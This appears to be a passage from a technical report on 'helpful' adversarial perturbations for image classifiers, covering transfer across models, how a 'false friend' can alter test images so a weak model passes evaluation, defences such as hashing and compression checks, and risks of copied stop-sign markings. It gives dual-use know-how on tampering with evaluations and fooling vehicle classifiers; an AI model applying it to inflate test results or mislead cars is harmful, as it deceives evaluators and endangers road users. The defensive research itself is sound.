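The correct answers probably came from the separate classifier that labels each image, which was chosen for its accuracy. Moon and colleagues' method, which takes the label from the source model, left the average almost unchanged at 90.2 per cent. The same doubt about where the correct answers come from applies to Yoo and colleagues' generator. It matters less here, because the owner of a road sign already knows the label and only needs other models to respond to it. A single downhill step on the source model raised accuracy on one of the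 ten networks from 93.9 to 95.4 per cent.

The choice of source model mattered a lot. Wang, Chang and colleagues perturbed images on five networks and tested them on XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained transformer. They also measured the cosine between each source model's gradients and the transformer's.

| Source model | Training | Cosine between gradients | Accuracy of XCiT-L12 |
|---|---|---|---|
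| None | – | – | 92.8% |
| ResNet-56 | Ordinary | 0.005 | 92.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.012 | 92.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.209 | 95.0% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Adversarial | 0.484 | 95.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.490 | 95.3% |

Perturbations made with ordinary source models gave no gain, while those made with adversarially trained models gave a gain of over 2 points. The smallest of the three did best, so a designer does not need a large model. The perturbations from adversarially trained models also looked alike, and on a picture of a car they showed the shape of a car. Those from ordinary models looked like unstructured noise.

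Perturbations made on the adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 also raised the accuracy of two ordinary networks, from 94.8 to 95.7 per cent and from 94.3 to 95.3 per cent. These gains are small, but they remove about a sixth of the remaining errors. An adversarially trained source model therefore seems the best starting point, even when the designer expects ordinary models to be used.

None of these experiments used a printed object. Salman and colleagues' printed patches apparently worked on a network with the same design but different weights, which is a much easier test than trying them on an unfamiliar car. Tao and colleagues leave for future research whether perturbations that make a bad model look good in a test transfer between flawed models. They point out that an attacker who could rely on such transfer would not need to know the model's structure or weights.

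### Targeted attacks as indirect evidence

Researchers have tested whether targeted attacks transfer between many more pairs of models, and early results were poor. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) ran PGD on VGG19 with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual limit. VGG19 gave the chosen label for 95.67 per cent of the perturbed images, but a WideResNet did so for only 0.25 per cent.

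Their own method trains a network to generate the perturbations for one chosen label. It makes the perturbed images resemble real images of the chosen class in the source model's internal features, rather than simply maximising the label's probability. It also preserves this resemblance when the images are rotated, cropped or recoloured. The table gives the share of images that each unseen network assigned to the chosen label, averaged over ten labels with about 50,000 photographs each.

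| Source and method | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, PGD | 0.31% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| VGG19, generator | 45.77% | 27.18% | 32.63% |
| Four VGG networks, generator | 71.41% | 50.78% | 48.03% |

The 32.63 per cent was four times the best earlier result for a generator on that pair. The first two rows used the same networks, so PGD's failure did not mean that the networks had too little in common for a perturbation to transfer. A designer whose marking fails on other models should therefore try a different optimisation method before giving up on transfer.

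Perturbations worked much less often on adversarially trained networks. Those made on an ordinary ResNet50 succeeded on only 4.63 per cent of images against a version trained to resist changes of up to 0.5/255, and on 0.56 per cent against one trained with a limit of 1/255. Wang, Chang and colleagues also found that perturbations made on ordinary source models didn't work on an adversarially trained network.

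The 10.7 per cent average in Liang and Pun's 2026 experiments shows that many targeted attacks still transfer poorly. It is not evidence of a decline since 2021, because the attacks and models differed.

These figures probably underestimate how well a helpful change of the same size would transfer. A targeted attack has to make the model classify a photograph of something else as a fire engine, whereas a helpful marking starts with a real fire engine, and it is generally easier to move a model toward the true label than toward another one. A designer can also change a road sign far more than the 16/255 budget allows. But a printed marking has to work when photographed as well as on a different model, and printed attacks developed on other detectors mostly failed on production cars.

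### Using several source models

A common way to improve transfer is to minimise the average loss over several source models. The parts of the gradient that the models share then add up, while the parts peculiar to each partly cancel. Suppose all the gradients have the same length and every pair of models has the same cosine, ρ. If the designer follows the average gradient of k source models, its cosine with an unseen model's gradient is

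ρ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

For ρ = 0.04, one source model gives a cosine of 0.04 and four give 0.076, nearly twice the effect. Extra source models help most when each shares only a little with the unseen one, but however many the designer adds, the cosine cannot exceed √ρ, which is 0.2 here.

Naseer and colleagues' results agree with this, at least in direction. Using four VGG networks raised success on the WideResNet from 32.63 to 48.03 per cent, and using four ResNets rather than one raised success on VGG19 from 78.15 to 90.43 per cent.

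Real models do not all have the same cosine, so adding a poorly chosen source model can reduce transfer. In Zhang, Dong and colleagues' counting task, the border made on InstructBLIP alone improved the four unseen models by 19.3 points, while the border made on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 together improved them by only 9.4. On house numbers, adding MiniGPT-4 as a second source raised the six-model average from 28.55 to 31.54 points, but the gain on the four unseen models fell slightly. The increase came entirely from MiniGPT-4, which had become a source model. A comparison between one source model and several should therefore count only results on models used in neither optimisation.

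### Running a transfer test

The tester should choose the unseen models before making the perturbation and not use them in any later decision about it. If someone tries 20 versions of a marking and keeps the one that works best on an "unseen" model, they have used that model to design the marking, so it is no longer unseen.

The models should differ from the source in more than one way, so that a failure reveals something about its cause.

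| Model under test | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| Source model | Whether the optimisation worked at all |
| Same design and training data, different random start | Whether the change depends on one set of weights |
| Same design, separate training data | Whether it depends on peculiarities of one dataset |
| Different family, same training data | Whether it depends on the design |
| Different family, separate training data | How it might do on an unknown system |
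| Adversarially trained model | Whether it works on models that ignore many small changes |

The audio experiment covers the first and fourth rows and comes close to the second. If it had stopped at UMX, the noise would have seemed to transfer quite well. "Separate training data" should mean different images, since two companies that fine-tune the same public model do not have independent systems.

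For each model, the tester should measure accuracy with no change, with random noise of equal size, with a perturbation made using one source model, and with a perturbation made using several. The random control has to take the same form as the perturbation. For example, Zhang, Dong and colleagues' perturbation is a border around a smaller picture. The smaller size could itself affect accuracy, so the control should be a random border of the same width around an equally small picture.

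Results for each model should appear separately, with the source models marked. An average gain of 4 points could mean that every model improved by 4, or that half improved by 12 and the other half got worse by 4. A drone operator with one known camera system may accept the second result, but a road authority could not.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 1,000 new images, and an unseen model classifies 800 of them correctly. A perturbation computed on one source model corrects 100 of the 200 errors and breaks 20 of the 800 correct answers. The unseen model now gets 880 right, so its accuracy rises from 80 to 88 per cent. The correction rate is 100/200, or 50 per cent, and the breakage rate is 20/800, or 2.5 per cent.

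The tester then repeats the measurement with random noise and with a perturbation from three source models. All the numbers are invented.

| Change to the images | Errors corrected | Right answers broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.0% |
| Random noise of equal size | 12 of 200 (6%) | 14 of 800 (1.8%) | 79.8% |
| Perturbation from one source model | 100 of 200 (50%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 88.0% |
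| Perturbation from three source models | 130 of 200 (65%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 91.4% |

Noise also corrects some errors, because any disturbance can move an image across a nearby decision boundary. But it makes about as many correct answers wrong, so the gain of 8 points must come from the pattern. With 1,000 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that gain is about 5.9 to 10.1 points. The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of images, and the gain on another model could be well outside it.

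If the source model had also started at 80 per cent and the perturbation had raised it to 99, the unseen model's gain of 8 points would be 42 per cent of the source model's 19-point gain. This share makes it easier to compare perturbations of different strengths. A strong perturbation that transfers 42 per cent of a large gain may still be more useful than a weak one that transfers 80 per cent of a small gain.

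The tester should also look at which right answers the perturbation made wrong. If the test set has 50 pictures of stop signs, 15 of the 20 new errors were among them, and the perturbation corrected no errors in that class, then accuracy on stop signs fell by 30 points while overall accuracy rose by 8.

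## Checking for flattered test results and counterfeit markings

The tests described so far are reliable only if nobody has tampered with the test images. Someone who wants a poor model to pass can alter them to lower its loss, so that it does well in the test but badly in use. Tao and colleagues call this person a false friend. A sticker that helps a camera recognise a stop sign may also be misused to make something else pass for one.

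### How a poor model passes

Before deploying a model, a developer or customer normally checks it on labelled images that were not in its training data. Tao and colleagues describe two ways a false friend could alter these images. In the first, testers collect pictures from the internet, as many do, and anyone can post altered ones there. The testers label the pictures by hand, which catches wrong labels but not faint changes to the pixels. In the second, self-driving cars must pass a test on designated routes to get a permit, and somebody posing as a road cleaner alters the signs along the route.

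Tao and colleagues tested which models an attacker could make look more accurate by perturbing the test images. They trained some networks on good and bad versions of CIFAR-10 and left others untrained. With full access to each network, they then ran 20 steps of PGD on every test image to lower the loss on its true label, using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on altered images |
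|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Normal | 94.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | Random labels | 9.8% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | Images altered to spoil training | 11.1% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 8.5% | 82.6% |
| Simple network with two hidden layers | None | 8.56% | 99.56% |
| VGG-16 | None | 9.76% | 57.25% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | None | 10.06% | 40.64% |

The network trained on random labels is the most worrying case, because it does no better than guessing on real images but gets a perfect score in the test. Untrained networks were less predictable, and the VGG-16 result had a standard deviation of 26.5 points across random starts. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 labels, altering the images raised the accuracy of an untrained ResNet-18 only from 0.49 to 4.50 per cent, but it raised the accuracy of one trained on random labels from 0.48 to 99.99 per cent.

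A score of 100 per cent would make most evaluators suspicious, but a false friend can aim for a believable one. If a model gets 8,000 of 10,000 images right, altering 1,500 of the rest so that it gets them right too raises its accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent. The other 8,500 images can stay unchanged, so a spot check of a few files might find nothing even if the evaluator had the originals for comparison.

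### Measuring how many errors can be hidden

Tao and colleagues define hypocritical risk as the share of images that a model classifies correctly after the most helpful change within the budget. Over a whole test set, this is the highest accuracy a false friend could produce. Because it includes images the model already gets right, they prefer to measure the risk on misclassified images alone. This gives the largest share of errors a false friend could hide, or the highest possible correction rate.

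Let e be the error rate on the original images, which they call the natural risk, and h the share of those errors that a false friend can hide. Images that are already correct need no change, so the flattered accuracy is

F = 1 − e × (1 − h)

For example, a ResNet-18 with PGD adversarial training scored 84.08 per cent on the original CIFAR-10 test images and 96.92 per cent on the altered ones. In 10,000 images, that means 1,592 errors on the originals and 308 on the altered versions. The alterations hid 1,284 errors, so h = 1,284/1,592, or about 81 per cent.

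Adversarial risk is the error rate under the most harmful changes within the budget. If a is the share of correct answers that an attack can break, then

adversarial risk = e + (1 − e) × a

The same network was 51.98 per cent accurate under attack, which gives a = 0.38. This formula does not contain h, because an image the network already misclassifies counts as an error whether or not a helpful change could correct it. Errors may therefore be easy to hide even when adversarial risk is low.

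Stability risk is the share of images whose predicted label can be changed at all, whether from right to wrong, from wrong to right or from one wrong label to another:

stability risk = (1 − e) × a + e × s

Here, s is the share of misclassified images whose predicted label a perturbation can change. It is at least as large as h, since correcting an error also changes the label. For the example network, the stability risk is therefore at least 0.8408 × 0.38 + 0.1592 × 0.81, or about 45 per cent. Training that reduces stability risk limits both kinds of manipulation, and Tao and colleagues use this result to argue for such training.

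These formulas are exact for any classifier because they only divide the images into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. The measured values of h and a are less certain because PGD may miss a change that would work, so the true risks could be higher. When Tao and colleagues used a different loss function and 100 steps, the flattered accuracy of the example network rose to 97.29 per cent, so about 83 per cent of its errors could be hidden.

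They also took images that adversarially trained networks had misclassified and tried to push them either to their true label or to one fixed label. Pushing them to the true label succeeded much more often, especially on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This is probably because a network that mistakes a wolf for a dog still gives "wolf" a fairly high probability but gives "teapot" a very low one. The success rates of ordinary targeted attacks will therefore understate how easily a false friend could improve a test score.

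### Training that makes errors harder to hide

Tao and colleagues compared PGD adversarial training with TRADES, an existing method aimed at stability, and with their own method, THRM. The last two add a penalty to the usual training loss:

average of [ L(f(x), y) + λ × KL(f(x), f(x′)) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. TRADES chooses the altered image x′ that changes the probabilities most. THRM chooses the x′ with the lowest loss on the true label, so the network learns to keep its wrong answer even when the image is altered to correct it. A larger λ puts more weight on consistency and less on accuracy.

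They also tested a certified network, designed so that if no brightness value changes by more than ε, no label's score changes by more than ε either. The true label can then gain at most ε and the leading label can lose at most ε, so no permitted change can put the true label ahead if it starts at least 2ε behind.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10. The last column is the difference between the flattered and the real accuracy, in percentage points.

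| Training or design | Real accuracy | Flattered accuracy | Errors hidden | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 100% | 100% | 5.6 |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.08% | 96.92% | 81% | 12.8 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 81.05% | 95.17% | 75% | 14.1 |
| THRM, λ = 40 | 81.19% | 94.18% | 69% | 13.0 |
| TRADES, λ = 100 | 65.82% | 79.30% | 39% | 13.5 |
| THRM, λ = 100 | 73.65% | 85.85% | 46% | 12.2 |
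| Certified network | 56.66% | 77.06% | 47% | 20.4 |

When both have about 81 per cent accuracy, THRM leaves fewer errors open to concealment than TRADES does. TRADES is more accurate under ordinary attacks, at 53.32 per cent compared with 40.80 per cent for THRM. Tao and colleagues recommend TRADES where both threats matter.

All these methods reduce the share of errors that can be hidden, but on CIFAR-10 they also add so many errors that the test score becomes more misleading. The ordinary network made few errors there, so its score was only 5.6 points too high. The methods look better on CIFAR-100, where THRM with λ = 100 cut the overstatement from 23.2 to 11.4 points, but it also lowered real accuracy from 76.72 to 62.72 per cent. Even its flattered score of 74.10 per cent was below the ordinary network's real accuracy.

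The certified network's guarantee holds for any change within the budget, however it is found. Tao and colleagues give an upper limit of 62.76 per cent on hidden errors, which guarantees that about 37 per cent cannot be hidden, although they describe nearly half as safe. In testing, PGD hid 47 per cent. TRADES with λ = 80 was more accurate, at 66.53 per cent, and had a smaller share of its errors hidden, at 41 per cent, but it has no guarantee.

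Making a classifier's errors harder to hide may unavoidably reduce its accuracy. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which the most accurate classifier is wrong an eighth of the time, and a small change to the input can correct every one of its errors. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong three-eighths of the time, but no perturbation can hide its errors because its answer never changes.

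Adversarial training also depends on clean training images. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) added loss-lowering perturbations to the training set. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose from 82.17 to 88.07 per cent, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.99 to 35.44 per cent. An evaluator who measured only ordinary accuracy would prefer the less robust network.

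### Keeping control of the test images

An evaluator who receives a finished model cannot change how its developer trained it, and a developer who wants to cheat has no reason to use THRM, but the evaluator can control the test images. Tao and colleagues stress the security of datasets but tested only training methods and network designs, so the evidence for the checks below comes from ordinary attacks or from other ways of cheating.

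The most direct protection is to keep the images away from anyone with an interest in the result. The evaluator can record where each image came from and compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that will almost certainly change if the file does. Recomputing the hashes just before the test will reveal any later changes. Somebody other than the model's supplier should keep the original hashes, since anyone who can replace both the images and the hashes can hide the change. Hashes can't reveal changes made before the evaluator obtained the image, which is the main risk with pictures from the internet.

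*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends provenance records and integrity checks for training data. It defines control of testing data as the ability to perturb inputs when a model is deployed. This definition does not cover someone who alters test images before deployment.

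They also note that poisoned training data which lowers a model's overall accuracy usually shows up in standard performance measures. This holds only if the test images are clean. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, poisoned training images cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.1 per cent, and a false friend could have hidden the damage completely by altering the test images.

### Using fresh images and a second model

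If the evaluator cannot be sure where the supplied images came from, the best check is to collect new ones. The developer should first commit to a final version of the model, because a developer who knows the test images can tailor the model to them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could score over 99 per cent on audit data its provider had seen but under 30 per cent on fresh samples from the same distribution.

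Fixing the model first does not stop a false friend, who needs a finished model to compute the perturbations. The evaluator must therefore also keep the new images from the supplier until the test is over. If the supplier has to run the model on its own computers, the evaluator should check that it processes the images unaltered. Otherwise the supplier could perturb them on arrival, although it would need to know or guess their true labels.

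Testing a classifier on a small sample of new images can expose a large overstatement of its accuracy. The adversarially trained network with a flattered score of 96.92 per cent would make about 16 errors on 100 new images. A network that really was that accurate would make about three, and would make at least ten in fewer than one in 500 such tests. Smaller overstatements take more images to detect, and an evaluator would need well over a thousand to tell 94 per cent accuracy from 96 per cent reliably.

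A model may score lower on new images because they are harder, even if no one cheated. The evaluator can check this by running a second, independently developed model on both the supplied and new images. Suppose the model under test scores 97 per cent on the supplied images and 84 per cent on the new ones, while the second model scores 90 and 89. The new images are only slightly harder for the second model, so the first model's 13-point drop needs another explanation. If both models had dropped by 13 points, harder images would be the likely cause.

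This comparison works only if the perturbations barely improve the second model's score. The transfer results in the previous section suggest that this is more likely when the model under test is an ordinary network than when it is adversarially trained. Using several comparison models with different designs and training data reduces the risk that the perturbations help all of them. The comparison cannot distinguish altered images from a model that its developer fitted to the test set, but the evaluator should reject the original score in either case.

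### Processing the images before scoring

Mild image processing may undo a perturbation and reveal the errors it hid. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) studied five kinds of processing, including cropping, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels, as defences against attacks. *Shield* (2018) explains that attacks tend to add fine detail, which JPEG compression discards, and reports that compression removed adversarial perturbations effectively over a wide range of quality settings.

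*Feature Squeezing* (2017) uses this to detect altered images. The model classifies each image before and after processing, and the detector adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. The total ranges from 0, when the lists are identical, to 2, when they give probability to entirely different labels. The detector flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold. An evaluator could use the same method to look for hypocritical examples, since a correct answer that disappears after light compression may have depended on a perturbation.

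Compression also changes some predictions on untouched images, so the evaluator needs control images from a trusted source. These do not need labels, because the evaluator only counts how often the prediction changes. If light compression changes 12 per cent of predictions on the supplied images and 2 per cent on similar trusted ones, the evaluator should check whether the changes on the supplied images mostly turn right answers into wrong ones.

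If a model's average confidence is much higher on the supplied images than on trusted ones, it may be responding to perturbations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, VGG16 gave the true labels of ImageNet photographs an average probability of 0.63, and the weak aid raised this to 1.000. A false friend can avoid such high confidence by stopping each search as soon as the label becomes correct, but images left that close to a decision boundary are probably more sensitive to compression.

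There is only weak evidence that processing an image works against a false friend who expects it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that feature squeezing detected attacked images with 99.74 per cent accuracy when the attacker did not account for it. It then describes attacks that produced the same classification with and without squeezing, so the detector did not flag them. A false friend could likewise lower the loss on both the original and the compressed image. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as defending a model against them.

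Loss-lowering perturbations can also survive compression, as the preemptive protection of Wang, Chang and colleagues did. A large change after processing is a reason to investigate, but images that show no such change may still contain these perturbations.

Road tests need different precautions, because the perturbation may be on a sign. The evaluator can choose the route at short notice, photograph the signs just before the test and compare them with earlier photographs. The evaluator can also replace a few signs with new ones and repeat the drive to see whether the car relied on markings that only the test route had.

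### When a marking works on the wrong object

A helpful marking usually has a large, visible pattern, so there is no hidden perturbation to look for. But somebody could put the pattern somewhere else, and a classifier that strongly associates it with stop signs may then detect a stop sign where there is none.

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) produced this effect deliberately with a printed sticker designed to make classifiers label a photograph "toaster". When the researchers put the sticker on a table, VGG16 classified the photograph as a toaster with 99 per cent confidence. They had optimised the sticker to work in any scene, without knowing the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects present.

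Salman and colleagues' helpful patches come from nearly the same optimisation as adversarial patches, but the designer of a helpful toaster patch averages the loss only over photographs of toasters, rather than photographs of all kinds of things. This optimisation neither rewards nor penalises a patch that makes the classifier label a kettle as a toaster. Pestana and colleagues' definition of an assistive image also sets no condition on how the pattern affects the recognition of other objects.

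Tests need to measure how easily a helpful patch makes a classifier misidentify the wrong object. The features that make the patch useful in bad weather are likely to make this error more common. If fog hides most of a stop sign and the classifier still recognises it from the border, the border is providing most of the evidence. The same border around an advertisement might then be enough by itself to make the classifier identify a stop sign.

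Publishing a helpful marking is less useful to an attacker who can already make an adversarial patch with a suitable source model than to somebody without those skills, who can photograph the marking and print a copy. The designers will already have made sure that it works in print, at different angles and perhaps on many models. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case that suggests real attackers often prefer simple methods. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing website detector had been unsure about and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

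Anyone can print a picture of an ordinary stop sign too, so being easy to copy is not in itself an objection to helpful markings. But people will recognise a fake stop sign and may remove it. A copied border or abstract sticker could affect cars while looking like decoration to people, so it is more likely to stay in place.

A designer could try to reduce the risk by adding a second term to the optimisation:

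minimise over p the average of L(f(A(x, p, T)), t) + λ × the average of L(f(A(z, p, T)), y)

As in the earlier formula for markings, A pastes the patch p into a photograph at a random position, size and angle, denoted T. The photograph x shows the right kind of object, labelled t, and z shows something else, labelled y. The second term penalises a patch that stops the classifier from recognising the other object. Salman and colleagues' method has no such term, and adding it might weaken the marking in fog, when little except the pattern is visible. The term would also protect only against models that respond to the pattern much as the source model does.

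### Tests for a marking

Earlier sections described how to test whether a marking helps on the right object and on other models. A designer also needs to know how often the marking makes a model misclassify other objects as the one it was designed for. The basic measure is the share of these other objects that the model misclassifies in this way, with and without the marking. If a model mistakes 1 per cent of plain speed-limit signs for stop signs and 15 per cent of those with the stop-sign border, the border adds 14 percentage points to the error rate.

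The tests should include:

1. **Similar objects.** A stop-sign marking should go on other road signs of the same size and shape, since these need the smallest push to pass as stop signs.
2. **Unrelated objects and bare surfaces.** The tester should put the marking on a wall, a van, a T-shirt and the road, because the toaster sticker worked on a table.
3. **Objects nearby.** The earlier check for whether a marking hides its neighbours matters here too, because adversarial patches can make a classifier ignore everything else in the scene.
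4. **Copies.** A photograph of the marking, printed on an ordinary printer or shown on a phone, is what a casual attacker would use. The tester should also try parts of the pattern, in case one corner is enough.
5. **Plain controls.** The plain patch and the printed photograph recommended earlier belong in these tests too. Here the photograph, of a real stop sign, shows whether the marking is any more dangerous than an ordinary fake.
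6. **The complete system.** A car may compare what it sees with a map, so the tester should record whether it actually brakes.

Each test should cover many distances, angles and lighting conditions. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, notes that printed patches do not fool classifiers consistently, partly because the viewpoint changes. A copied marking that fails in one photograph may therefore work in another. For a moving car, a brief success may be enough, since some commercial systems remember a sign after it is out of view. The tester should report both the longest run of consecutive frames in which the wrong object passed and the average over all frames.

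If none of 300 independent trials with wrong objects produces a false stop sign, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Frames from the same video are not independent, so 300 frames of one van provide much less evidence than 300 different objects in different places.

The acceptable rate of false recognitions depends on what the system does with the answer. A warehouse robot that picks up the wrong coffee pot can put it back, and the warehouse controls who can attach markings. A car that brakes sharply on a motorway because of a sticker on a van could cause a crash, and anyone can buy a sticker. For road signs, the designer should therefore set a limit on false recognitions before starting, and reject any marking that exceeds it, even if the marking works very well on real signs.
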